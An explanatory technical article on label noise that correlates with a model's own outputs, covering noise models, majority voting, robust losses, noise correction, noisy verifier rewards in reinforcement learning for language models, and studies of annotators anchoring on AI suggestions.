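# Why label noise that follows a model's own outputs defeats standard noisy-label learning

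## What label noise is and what it means for it to depend on the model

Label noise means wrong labels in a machine-learning model's training data. For example, a photograph of a dog may be tagged "cat", or a maths problem may have a wrong answer in its key. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) cites rates between 8.0% and 38.5% for real-world datasets and reviews 62 methods for training a decent model despite the errors. Most of these methods assume that the errors fall at random, or at random within each class. That assumption fails when the labels come from people who have seen the model's answers, from events the model has influenced, or from the model itself. Wrong labels are then concentrated on the inputs the model already gets wrong, and training on them tends to reinforce its mistakes.

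### Labels, training and retraining

Supervised training needs examples in pairs: an input x, such as an image or a patient's record, and a label, which names one of K possible classes. Write y for the true label and ỹ for the observed label, the one that somebody actually recorded. A label is wrong when ỹ ≠ y. A model is a function f with a large number of adjustable parameters, and f(x) is the class it gives for x. (Strictly, a classifier outputs a probability for every class, and f(x) is the class with the highest one.) Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss over N examples:

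(1/N) Σ ℓ(output for xᵢ, ỹᵢ)

The loss ℓ is small when the model's output agrees with the label and large when it does not. The formula uses the given label ỹ rather than the true label y, so training pushes the model to match ỹ even when it is wrong, and a large network is flexible enough to do so. Song and colleagues describe experiments in which deep networks fitted an entire training set at any proportion of corrupted labels and then did badly on new data.

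Operators update most deployed models because populations shift and policies change. In each retraining round, they deploy a model fₜ, collect labels while it is in use, and fit the next model, fₜ₊₁, to those labels. This means fₜ can influence the labels used to train fₜ₊₁. In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) describe how this can lead to "error amplification", in which model errors corrupt later labels, each update reinforces those errors, and the model eventually predicts its own outputs instead of what its builders wanted it to predict. They add that once a model is part of the decision process, nobody can separate human from machine error in the collected labels.

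### Noise models in order of generality

A noise model is a rule for how ỹ arises from y. The simplest is symmetric noise, in which every label has the same chance η of being wrong, and a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes:

P(ỹ = j | y = i) = 1 − η if j = i, and η/(K − 1) otherwise

Here η is the noise rate, the share of labels that are wrong, and it alone specifies the noise process. Class-conditional noise instead uses a K-by-K table T, with P(ỹ = j | x, y = i) = Tᵢⱼ, so dogs can be mislabeled as cats more often than as fish. These probabilities still don't depend on the input x, so a sharp photograph of a dog and a blurry one are equally likely to be mislabeled.

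Instance-dependent noise drops that restriction. The distribution of the observed label is P(ỹ | x, y), which may differ between two inputs of the same class. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) gives the example of a dog photograph whose contrast is reduced step by step until the fur, snout and ears disappear and the remaining silhouette could equally be a black cat's. A single noise rate doesn't show how this kind of noise varies across inputs, so one needs the local noise rate η(x), the probability that the label at x is wrong. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (Olmin and Lindsten, 2022) uses an intermediate case where the probability of an error varies with x but the wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes. If that probability is constant, the noise is symmetric.

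Theory has concentrated on the simpler of these noise models. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) described earlier work on noise-robust losses as limited to symmetric and class-conditional noise. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (Hu and Ma, 2026) still lists the same three models as widely used: symmetric, class-conditional (which it calls asymmetric) and instance-dependent.

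Model-correlated noise adds one more argument:

P(ỹ | x, y, f(x))

The chance of a wrong label now depends on what a model outputs for that input, and label errors coincide with model errors. For one fixed model, this model-correlated noise is a special case of instance-dependent noise. If f always gives the same answer to the same input, f(x) is just another property of x, like blur or contrast, and the expression reduces to P(ỹ | x, y). Any theorem that holds for all instance-dependent noise therefore covers model-correlated noise.

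Model-correlated noise is a special case of instance-dependent noise that deserves its own name partly because of where its errors fall. Instance-dependent noise in general can fall on blurred photographs or long documents whether or not the model handles them well. Model-correlated noise falls on the inputs where f(x) ≠ y, and the wrong label is often the model's own answer. When the two match, the loss is low, so training does little to correct the model's mistake.

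The noise pattern also changes when the model is retrained, because the model's errors change and the wrong labels in the next batch change with them. The local noise rate therefore needs a time index, ηₜ(x), and an estimate from one round describes a model that may no longer be in use.

Model-correlated noise follows the outputs of a particular model, and in experiments that model is usually not the one being trained. Dawson and Polikar (2021), in *Rethinking Noisy Label Models*, describe a common recipe for instance-dependent noise in which a network is trained on clean data and its outputs become the noisy labels. Islam and colleagues describe a newer variant that uses a pool of classifiers as synthetic annotators. How strongly such noise correlates with the learner depends on how many mistakes the learner shares with the annotating network, and the noise stays fixed during training because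 the annotating network never changes. A method that does well on such a benchmark can handle its instance-dependent noise, but has perhaps been only partly tested on noise that follows the learner's own outputs.

The true label y needs some care as well when a model's decisions change events. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) distinguishes decisions that alter the retraining data from decisions that alter the outcome before anyone observes it. Suppose a lender's model rates a sound borrower as risky, the lender charges a punishing rate, and the borrower defaults. The record "defaulted" is accurate as history. It is a wrong label if the question was whether the borrower would have repaid on ordinary terms, and y has to mean the answer to that question. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this pattern a self-fulfilling feedback loop. (The opposite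 also happens: a correct medical warning leads to treatment, the illness never comes, and the record contradicts a model that was right. That label depends on f(x) too, but its error coincides with a model success.)

### A running example

Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of inputs in a two-class task. A labeller sees the model's answer for each input before recording a label. With probability a, the adoption probability, the labeller copies that answer. Otherwise the labeller judges alone and errs with probability e = 0.1, regardless of the input or the model's answer. A label made without copying is called an independent label.

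Where the model is wrong, a wrong label can arise in two ways. The labeller copies, or the labeller judges alone and slips. Where the model is right, copying gives a correct label and only the slip remains. So the local noise rate is

η(x) = a + (1 − a)e where the model is wrong,

η(x) = (1 − a)e where the model is right.

The gap between the two equals a. When a = 0, the noise is symmetric, and when a = 1, every label is a pseudo-label, meaning it is taken from the model's own prediction.

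The noise rate averaged over all inputs is 0.1a + (1 − a)e, and e was set to 0.1 so that this rate is 10% for every a. Someone who counts the wrong labels in a random sample will find about one in ten, whether the labellers copy everything or nothing.

The closest published relative of this set-up is a model of retraining by Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*. Their illustration is an image tagger trained on public photographs. Some users tag new photographs by hand and others accept the tagger's suggestion, and both kinds end up in the next training set. Formally, each round adds m examples with human labels and k examples labelled by the latest model:

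Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ ∪ {m pairs (x, y)} ∪ {k pairs (x, fₜ₋₁(x))}

If the tagger consistently turns female doctors into nurses, the k new pairs carry that error into the next model. The fraction k/(m + k) corresponds to a. Taori and Hashimoto treat the human labels as correct, so e = 0. They also keep all the old data, so the first clean dataset continues to dilute the tagger's labels. They assume that the tags do not influence which photographs people take.

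A constant e is probably the least realistic assumption in the running example. People and models tend to get the same hard cases wrong, and some evidence suggests that models of different families do too. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), a second labelling model disagreed with the reference label on 37 of 1,065 test items. The classifier under study was wrong on 39.9% of those 37 and on 12.2% of the rest, even though the second model saw only the message and the answer options and so was not copying the classifier. Thirty-seven items is a small sample, and some of their reference labels may be wrong, in which case a correct answer from the classifier would be counted as an error. Still, if the pattern holds, label errors are more common on items the model gets wrong, even at a = 0. Unlike copied errors, these errors do not change when the classifier is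 retrained.

### Rewards in place of labels

Language models acquire much of their skill at mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) traces the term to a training recipe called Tülu 3. The model receives a problem x and writes a group of G answers. A verifier, usually a program, compares each final answer with a reference answer or runs the generated code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The most common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), converts each answer's reward rᵢ into a score relative to its group, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean)/(standard deviation). It then changes the parameters to make answers with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable. When all G answers earn the same reward, every Aᵢ is zero and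 the model learns nothing from the problem. A verifier can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative) because either its program or the reference is faulty. The true reward is the one a perfect verifier would give.

The noise models carry over with small changes. Gupta and Joshi count an error as random when its probability depends on nothing about the problem or the response except whether the answer is right. This corresponds to class-conditional noise, with "right" and "wrong" as the two classes. Systematic errors, the subject of *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), occur when outputs with a certain property consistently get the wrong reward. In both cases, a false positive by definition rewards a model error. If the errors are systematic, the same wrong answer will be rewarded again on the next attempt, whereas if they are random it usually won't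 be, as long as false positives are rare.

In ordinary classification every wrong label adds to the loss, but a wrong reference answer affects what the model learns only if the model sometimes produces that answer. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong label inactive if the model has no chance of producing it and active if it has some. Suppose the key gives 7 for a problem whose answer is 12. If the model never answers 7, all its attempts earn 0, the advantages are zero, and the computation is wasted. If it answers 7 now and then, only those attempts earn a reward, and training makes them more frequent. So even when the person who wrote the key has never seen the model, a wrong answer in the key can only reinforce a mistake the model can already make. The line between zero and non-zero probability is a simplification,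 since Yang and colleagues' experiments made inactive labels from strings that the model was merely unlikely to output.

### An earlier model or the current one

Labels can depend on an earlier version of the model or on its current version. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, took mistakes that the language model Qwen2.5-Math-7B had made on a set of maths problems and trained the same model with them as the wrong reference answers. These labels match errors the model is prone to at the first step, but they stay fixed as the model changes. Yang and colleagues created their active noise by replacing correct labels during training with wrong answers the model had just generated. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used no outside labels. At each step, the current model answers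 a problem 32 times, and its most frequent answer serves as the label for that step.

The same choice exists in supervised learning, where changing labels can work better than fixed ones. *Online pseudo labeling for polyp segmentation with momentum networks* (2022) compares two ways of training a "student" network to mark polyps in medical images using labels from a "teacher" network. In the offline version, the teacher never changes, so each image keeps the same label. In the online version, a running average of the student's parameters updates the teacher after each pass through the data, and the labels change with it. The online version gave better results.

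Repeatedly retraining a deployed model combines fixed and changing label noise. In each round, labellers see the outputs of the current model, fₜ, and their labels follow those outputs. The labels stay fixed while fₜ₊₁ is trained on them. Once fₜ₊₁ is deployed, labellers see its outputs instead, and the next set of labels follows those.

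## Why averaging, robust losses and noise correction work when errors are independent

Label errors that are independent of the model's errors tend to cancel out over many labels, and those that remain have a simple form that training can tolerate or undo. Majority voting, robust losses and noise correction all depend on this, and the proof behind each method includes a step that holds only because the errors are independent.

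### Majority vote

Suppose n labellers judge the same input in a two-class task. Each errs with probability e, and one labeller's slip makes another's no more likely. The probability that k particular labellers are wrong and the other n − k are right is then eᵏ(1 − e)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. For odd n, the majority is wrong when more than half of the labellers are, so

P(wrong majority) = Σ C(n, k) eᵏ(1 − e)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k > n/2

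where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k labellers out of n. With five labellers and e = 0.1 this gives

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856

or about 0.9%. One labeller is wrong 10% of the time, a majority of three 2.8%, of seven 0.27% and of eleven 0.03%. The sum never exceeds (4e(1 − e))^(n/2), which is 0.6ⁿ here, so the error falls exponentially as labellers are added.

The formula multiplies the labellers' error probabilities, which assumes their errors are independent. Five labellers who all copy the same answer are no better than one. The result also requires e to be below one half for the given input. If 60% of labellers mislabel a misleading photograph, a majority vote of five is wrong 68% of the time.

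Most datasets have only one label per input, but training does some averaging of its own, because a model has to fit many similar inputs with the same parameters. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, log(1/uᵢ), where i is the given label and uᵢ is the probability the model assigns to it. With unlimited data, a flexible model minimises this loss by outputting the label frequencies P(ỹ | x). Under symmetric noise the true class keeps a share 1 − η of the labels and every other class gets η/(K − 1), so the true class is still the most common one as long as

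η < (K − 1)/K

With ten classes and unlimited data, averaging can recover the correct label even when almost 90% of labels are wrong, provided the errors are spread evenly across the other classes (symmetric noise). But real training sets are finite, and a large network can memorise individual wrong labels instead of averaging over them. In *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017) trained networks on MNIST, a ten-class set of handwritten digits. With 60% symmetric noise, test accuracy under cross-entropy fell from 99.4% to 58.9%.

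### Symmetric losses

The remedy that Ghosh and colleagues propose is a different loss. They call a loss symmetric if its values over all K possible labels add up to the same constant C, whatever the input and whatever the model:

Σᵢ ℓ(f(x), i) = C

(This symmetry is a property of the loss and has nothing to do with symmetric noise, although the theorem needs both.) Write R(f) for the clean risk, the expected loss of model f on true labels, and R̃(f) for its expected loss on observed labels. Under symmetric noise,

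R̃(f) = E[(1 − η) ℓ(f(x), y) + (η/(K − 1)) Σ_{i≠y} ℓ(f(x), i)]

Because the loss is symmetric, the sum over wrong classes equals C − ℓ(f(x), y). Substituting and collecting terms gives

R̃(f) = Cη/(K − 1) + (1 − ηK/(K − 1)) R(f)

The first term is the same for every model. The factor in front of R(f) is positive when η < (K − 1)/K, so the model with the lowest clean risk also has the lowest noisy risk. For two classes and 10% noise, R̃(f) = 0.1C + 0.8R(f), so the noise shrinks the differences in risk between models by a fifth but doesn't change their order. The derivation relies on independence to move η outside the average over inputs, which is valid only if η is the same at every input.

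Mean absolute error (MAE) satisfies the condition. For a given label i it equals 2 − 2uᵢ, and since the probabilities sum to 1, the total over all labels is always 2K − 2. Cross-entropy does not satisfy it, because its loss, log(1/uᵢ), grows without limit as uᵢ approaches zero. Squared error isn't symmetric either, but its total stays between K − 1 and 2K − 2, and in the experiments its robustness mostly lies between the other two. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry, 2014) had already shown that for two classes, several non-convex losses are symmetric and the standard convex ones, such as the hinge loss of support vector machines, are not. Convex losses are easier to minimise, but *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) proves that under mild conditions there is essentially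 only one convex symmetric multi-class loss. This multi-class unhinged loss equals the average of the model's raw class scores minus the score of the given label.

The gradients show how MAE resists noise. As the score of the given label i rises, cross-entropy falls at a rate of 1 − uᵢ and MAE at a rate of 2uᵢ(1 − uᵢ). If the model gives the label a probability of 1%, those rates are 0.99 and about 0.02, so under MAE such low-probability labels have little effect on training. This helps when errors are random, because those labels are wrong more often than most, but with model-correlated noise they may be the correct ones. It also slows training, because the model initially gives many correct labels a low probability too.

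On MNIST with 60% noise, MAE kept 98.0% accuracy while cross-entropy dropped to 58.9%. MAE did less well on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Both losses reached 78.1% on clean labels, but at 60% noise cross-entropy fell to 30.8% and MAE to 53.3%. MAE therefore dropped 25 points at a noise rate well below the theorem's limit of 90%. The theorem applies to the exact minimiser of the expected loss, but a training run has limited data and an imperfect optimiser. Ghosh and colleagues also bound the error due to limited data, and noise multiplies that bound by 1/(1 − ηK/(K − 1)), which is 3 for ten classes and 60% noise. Lemire Paquin and colleagues describe MAE as prone to underfitting and often worse than cross-entropy on clean data, which is why much later work tries to combine the two losses.

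Part of the theorem survives when the noise rate varies between inputs, provided the wrong label is still equally likely to be any other class. Repeating the derivation with η(x) in place of η gives

R̃(f) = constant + E[(1 − Kη(x)/(K − 1)) ℓ(f(x), y)]

When the noise rate η(x) varies with the input, it can't be factored out of the average, so the noise acts as a weight on each input. Tolerance then also requires that the local noise rate be below (K − 1)/K at every input, which keeps all the weights positive, and that some model have a clean risk of zero. A model with zero loss at every input is the best one however the inputs are weighted. If the lowest achievable clean risk is some R* > 0, models have to accept errors on some inputs to avoid errors on others, and the weights can change which model is best. The clean risk of the model trained on noisy labels can then rise to R*/(1 − Kη_max/(K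 − 1)), where η_max is the highest local noise rate. With two classes and a peak rate of 40%, that is five times R*. The limit on the local rate for two classes is one half, which copied labels can exceed wherever the model is wrong.

Robustness to class-conditional noise also requires a clean risk of zero and a bound on the loss, which MAE meets. The correct label must also remain the most common one within each class. Ghosh and colleagues tested this with randomly generated noise tables. On MNIST, MAE scored 97.1% and cross-entropy 57.8%. On CIFAR-10, squared error scored 62.5%, slightly above MAE's 61.4%.

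### Noise correction

MAE can be used without knowing how noisy the labels are. Noise correction takes the noise rates as an input and can then keep whatever loss one prefers. Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry credit Natarajan and colleagues (2013) with a version for two classes and class-conditional noise. Let the classes be 0 and 1, with noise rates ρ₀ = P(ỹ = 1 | y = 0) and ρ₁ = P(ỹ = 0 | y = 1). The aim is a corrected loss ℓ̃ whose average over noisy labels equals the ordinary loss on the true label. Writing ℓ(1) for the loss when the label is 1, and so on, this means

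(1 − ρ₁) ℓ̃(1) + ρ₁ ℓ̃(0) = ℓ(1)

ρ₀ ℓ̃(1) + (1 − ρ₀) ℓ̃(0) = ℓ(0)

These are two linear equations in two unknowns, and their solution is

ℓ̃(1) = [(1 − ρ₀) ℓ(1) − ρ₁ ℓ(0)] / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

ℓ̃(0) = [(1 − ρ₁) ℓ(0) − ρ₀ ℓ(1)] / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

If 10% of the labels in both classes are wrong, and the loss is 0 when the model agrees with the label and 1 when it doesn't, the corrected loss is −0.125 for agreement and 1.125 for disagreement. On inputs where the model is right, nine labels in ten agree with it, so the average corrected loss is 0.9 × (−0.125) + 0.1 × 1.125 = 0. Where the model is wrong, the proportions reverse and the average is 1. Both averages are the same as they would be with clean labels.

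With K classes, the same idea uses the noise table T from the definition of class-conditional noise. Stack the K losses into a vector, and the corrected losses are T⁻¹ times that vector. This is called backward correction because it reverses the noise process. In *Learning in the Presence of Corruption*, van Rooyen and Williamson (2015) show that it works for any corruption with a linear inverse. With n noisy examples, their bound on the excess error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as it does with clean data, but it is multiplied by the largest value of the corrected loss. In the example above that value is 1.125 instead of 1, so matching the clean bound takes about 27% more data. With 40% noise in both classes the value is 3, so it takes nine times as much. They also give a rule for buying data, which ranks sources by price times the square of that value. Under this rule, labels that are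 wrong 40% of the time are the better purchase only if they cost less than about a seventh as much as labels that are wrong 10% of the time.

Forward correction leaves the loss unchanged and adds the noise to the model's predictions. If the model gives class i a probability uᵢ, the predicted probability of observing label j is Σᵢ uᵢTᵢⱼ, which training compares with the observed label. For example, if the model gives "dog" a probability of 1 for a photograph, and T has 10% of dogs labelled as cats, the predicted probability of the label "cat" is 10% instead of zero. Occasional "cat" labels then produce a moderate loss and do not push the model away from "dog". With enough data, the model fits best when its noisy predictions match the label frequencies, and if T is invertible, the uᵢ then equal the true class probabilities. Forward correction never divides by 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁, so it avoids the very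 large losses that backward correction produces when noise is heavy.

Both versions rely on independence when they apply one table T to every input. If the noise differs between inputs of the same class, an average T overcorrects at some inputs and undercorrects at others. T itself is usually estimated from the same noisy data or from a small set of checked labels.

### Noisy rewards

For language models trained by RLVR, the same algebra is simpler because a reward takes only two values. Let r be the verifier's reward and r* the true reward, and reuse ρ₀ for the false positive rate and ρ₁ for the false negative rate. A wrong answer earns ρ₀ on average and a right one earns 1 − ρ₁, so if errors depend only on correctness,

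E[r | r*] = ρ₀ + J r*, where J = 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁

J is Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers at the same rate, and negative for one that passes wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones. It is also the denominator in the corrected loss above.

Reinforcement learning moves the parameters along the average of r × G, where G is the direction that makes the sampled answer more probable. The average of G alone is zero, because the probabilities of all answers sum to 1 and cannot all rise together. Therefore

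E[rG] = ρ₀E[G] + J E[r*G] = J E[r*G]

The average update points in the same direction as with a perfect verifier and is J times as long. This result assumes that, once correctness is fixed, the verifier's error is independent of which answer the model sampled, as Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) state in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. The assumption allows us to replace r with ρ₀ + J r* in the first equality. If the verifier accepts one kind of wrong answer more readily than others, r is still correlated with G once correctness is fixed, and the direction changes.

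Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what repeated updates do. Let p be the probability that the model answers a given problem wrongly. Under GRPO, the average score of right answers exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This leads to

dp/dt = −λ (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

with λ for the learning rate. If J is positive, p falls towards 0. If J is zero, p has no tendency to move, and if J is negative, p rises towards 1. Noise that leaves J above zero therefore changes the rate of learning but not its fate, hence the paper's title. (A problem the model never solves stays unsolved, since p = 1 also makes the right-hand side zero.) Rad and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open language model, to write Python programs and added random reward errors. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was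 negative.

They estimate that training takes roughly twice as many steps at J = 0.5. That is about right while p is near one half, but their formulas imply a larger slowdown later. With a perfect verifier, σ shrinks as the model improves, which amplifies the update, and the remaining error falls in proportion to 1/t². If the verifier rejects some right answers, σ stays above zero and the error falls only as 1/t. Cutting a small remaining error tenfold then takes about ten times as many steps, compared with about three times as many for a perfect verifier. A run with a fixed number of steps can therefore finish well short of the noise-free result, even though it would eventually get there with more training. In these experiments, Gupta and Joshi report final scores at J = 0.3 of 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without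 noise.

The equation may explain the gap between 16.0 and 14.6. When a model is wrong 85% of the time, a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 60% give σ = 0.35, while swapping the two rates gives σ = 0.48. J is 0.3 in both cases, but learning is about a third faster when the false negative rate is the higher one.

### Experiments with random reward flips

Training can tolerate many wrong rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, so that right answers earned nothing and wrong ones earned 1. Accuracy on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 maths problems, still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% for clean rewards. When the rewards were reversed on 50% of the questions, the model did not learn, as expected at J = 0.

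With 40% of rewards flipped, J averages 0.2, but on any single question it is either 1 or −1. On a reversed question, every update favours wrong answers, so the equation for p predicts failure. The model presumably improved because all questions share the same parameters and the correctly rewarded majority outweighed the reversed ones. Such averaging across questions works only if the reversed questions have little in common.

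The same treatment made Llama-3.1-8B collapse at 30% flips, where the average J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. So a positive J doesn't guarantee success for every model, and the Qwen result may make the theory look more accurate than it is. In experiments by Shao and colleagues (2026), which Gupta and Joshi also review, entirely random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, even though random rewards have J = 0 and should produce no learning. Other model families gained little or got worse, and researchers still disagree about the cause. One possible explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the benchmark, since it could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from their first 60%, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

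The distribution of the flips also matters. According to Gupta and Joshi, Plesner and colleagues flipped all the rewards in up to 15% of answer groups and stayed within 2 points of the clean result. When they flipped 10% of individual rewards instead, the result fell by 3.0 to 4.7 points. GRPO's normalisation probably explains the difference. If all eight answers in a group are right, the group produces no update, whether the rewards are clean or all flipped. Flipping a single reward gives that answer a score of −2.6 and the other seven +0.4, which produces a sizeable update that is entirely noise. This noise averages out over many groups but adds variance in the meantime.

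El Mansouri and colleagues report the largest drops in accuracy. They trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, and independent flips lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. Gupta and Joshi point out that the set-up lacked clipping, a standard limit on the size of each update. Restoring it in a short test recovered about 6 points. The set-up also included a KL penalty, which penalises the model for moving away from its starting point and can lower the final accuracy however long training lasts. Before any normalisation, the noisy objective is J × (true reward) − β × (KL penalty), plus a constant. Dividing by J gives the objective for training on clean rewards with a penalty of β/J. At J = 0.4, the pull towards the starting point is therefore 2.5 times as strong.

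### Correcting rewards

Backward correction replaces the observed reward r with (r − ρ₀)/J, where ρ₀ is the false positive rate, ρ₁ is the false negative rate and J = 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁. The average of the corrected reward equals the true reward r*. With ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2, a pass counts as 1.29 and a fail as −0.14. The forward version in Cai and colleagues weights a pass by ρ₁ and a fail by ρ₁ − 1. These weights average zero for right answers and −J for wrong ones, and computing them requires only ρ₁.

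The forward correction only shifts the reward, and the backward correction shifts and rescales it. The uncorrected update already had the right average direction, so under the assumptions of the proof a correction can change only its length and variance. GRPO's normalisation would cancel any such shift or rescaling, so Cai and colleagues insert the corrected values directly into the update. Their corrected and uncorrected runs may therefore also differ in normalisation, which could account for some of the reported gain. This reading is consistent with one of their tests, where the true false negative rate was 0.2 and the forward method performed about equally well when given any rate from 0.1 to 0.3. An error in that rate changes only a constant offset.

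A small language model rechecked a sample of the answers rejected by a real rule-based checker to estimate the checker's false negative rate. Adding forward correction raised average accuracy on six maths benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points across four models, compared with using the checker alone.

The gains were much larger in a test that deliberately broke the constant-rate assumption. False positives stayed at 20%, but the checker rejected 5% of right answers in low-risk formats and 45% in high-risk ones, such as decimals. Without correction, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B ended at 17.6%, below the 20.3% it had scored before training. It reached 31.2% with backward correction and 31.9% with forward correction. The J analysis doesn't explain the drop to 17.6%, since right answers were more likely to pass than wrong ones in every format. Unlike random noise, the flips were a fixed function of the problem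 and the answer, so a wrong answer that passed once would pass every time.

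## How labels come to depend on the model being trained

A model's mistakes can enter its training labels when annotators correct its suggestions, when its decisions change the outcomes that later serve as labels, when users rate its answers, or when its predictions are used directly as labels. The adoption probability a from the running example puts these cases on a common scale, from 0 for an independent labeller to 1 for a pseudo-label. Researchers can estimate the values in between with an experiment that collects labels both with and without the model's output.

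### Annotators who correct a model's suggestions

Many annotation projects run a model first and ask people to correct its output. Any model error they don't correct becomes a label error.

Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, ran an early controlled test of this practice on grammar. Annotators gave each word a part-of-speech tag, such as noun or verb, linked it to the word it depends on, and named the relation. Five MIT students with months of practice annotated 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For every sentence, one student annotated from scratch and another reviewed the result to produce a human reference. A third student corrected the output of a program called Turbo, and a fourth corrected the combined output of two other programs, the Stanford tagger and the RBG parser. The reviewers did not know whether a person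 or a program had produced the draft. To approve each line, they had to delete a mark, a step meant to stop them from approving lines without checking them.

The Turbo tagger agreed with the human reference on 95.32% of tags, and with the labels a student had corrected from its own output on 97.62%. Its apparent error rate therefore fell from 4.68% to 2.38%, a drop of 49%. Under the copying model, a reviewer who copies never disagrees with the program, and one who judges alone disagrees as often as the human reference does. The relative drop in disagreement therefore equals the adoption probability, a. This gives 0.49 for tags with either tagger. For dependency links, counting both the link and its relation, a is 0.39 for Turbo and 0.32 for RBG.

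The same data offer a check on the copying model, because Berzak and colleagues also scored each program on labels corrected from its rival's output. The two taggers differ from each other on 3.03% of words. If reviewers copy the Stanford tagger with probability 0.49, Turbo should disagree with their labels on

0.51 × 4.68% + 0.49 × 3.03% = 3.87%

of words. The measured figure is 3.57%, and the three parallel comparisons also come out 0.4 to 0.8 points below the prediction. Reviewers probably copied more readily where both programs gave the same answer, perhaps because such answers look more plausible. If so, a varies between inputs, and 0.49 is only an average.

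Some of the adopted answers may not have been errors. For each sentence, the remaining student compared the competing versions without knowing their sources. When a reviewer had approved a tag that only Turbo proposed, these judges preferred the human reference in 85% of 48 cases. When both taggers had proposed the approved tag, they preferred the human reference in 52% of 243 cases, close to chance. The adoption probability for clear mistakes is therefore probably lower than 0.49.

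Agreement between annotators does not reveal the problem, because two people who copy the same suggestion agree whether or not it is right. Berzak and colleagues report that in experiments for the Penn Treebank, a large grammar dataset, Marcus and colleagues (1993) found that annotators agreed on 92.8% of tags when they worked from scratch and 96.5% when they corrected a tagger's output. Marcus and colleagues also judged the corrected labels to be better, but Berzak and colleagues found the reverse after they gave the from-scratch annotations a review round as well.

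*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured a larger shift on a more subjective task. In the study, 410 crowdworkers tagged excerpts from recorded community conversations. The main set had 200 excerpts about Covid-19 in New York, with 20 possible labels such as "mistrust or skepticism", and five people tagged each excerpt. One group saw no suggestions. Other groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or as highlighted boxes in the form.

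Without suggestions, a majority of the five annotators chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed. With suggestions, a majority chose 81% to 87%, depending on the format. Setting 0.40 + 0.60a equal to those two figures gives an adoption probability, a, of 0.68 to 0.78 for the majority label. If all five annotators are alike and judge independently, each chose the proposed label about 45% of the time without suggestions and 68% to 73% with them, which makes a about 0.42 to 0.51 per person. Unanimous choices rose from 8% to between 28% and 38%, which implies a per-person value of 0.43 to 0.56. A vote of five, which reduces independent errors, would therefore have raised adoption here. The per-person figures are rough because labels differ in difficulty.

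Copied suggestions also inflate the model's evaluation scores. GPT-4's average F1 score, which penalises both missed and surplus labels, was 0.47 against the majority labels of unassisted annotators and 0.79 against the labels of annotators who had seen its suggestions as text. One label, for people who based health decisions on data, went from 4 excerpts to 19. Because the task has no answer key beyond the crowd's own judgement, these figures measure how far annotators moved towards the model's labels, but not how many of the labels they adopted were wrong.

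In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used a task with correct answers. They asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen offered a figure "according to the AI", but the researchers had written the suggestions themselves to control the errors. Each participant checked ten tables. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong, and four of the remaining seven were wrong. The researchers also varied whether participants who rejected a figure had to enter the correct one, and whether the top 10% would earn a £0.75 bonus, giving eight conditions in all.

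How often participants caught a mistake depended far more on its type than on the conditions. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or emissions category, and 31% of errors they could recognise only by applying the reporting rules. Everyone saw suggestions, so nobody knows how many participants would have made the same mistakes unaided. But under the copying model, the miss rate equals a + (1 − a)e, which is never less than the adoption rate a, so adoption was at most 0.18, 0.23 and 0.69 for the three kinds of error.

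Participants who had to enter a corrected figure rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the rest, but this gap disappeared once the researchers controlled for differences between participants. Neither the bonus nor the quality of the first three suggestions made a meaningful difference. However, among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey a week earlier, those who thought well of AI and automation accepted more wrong figures.

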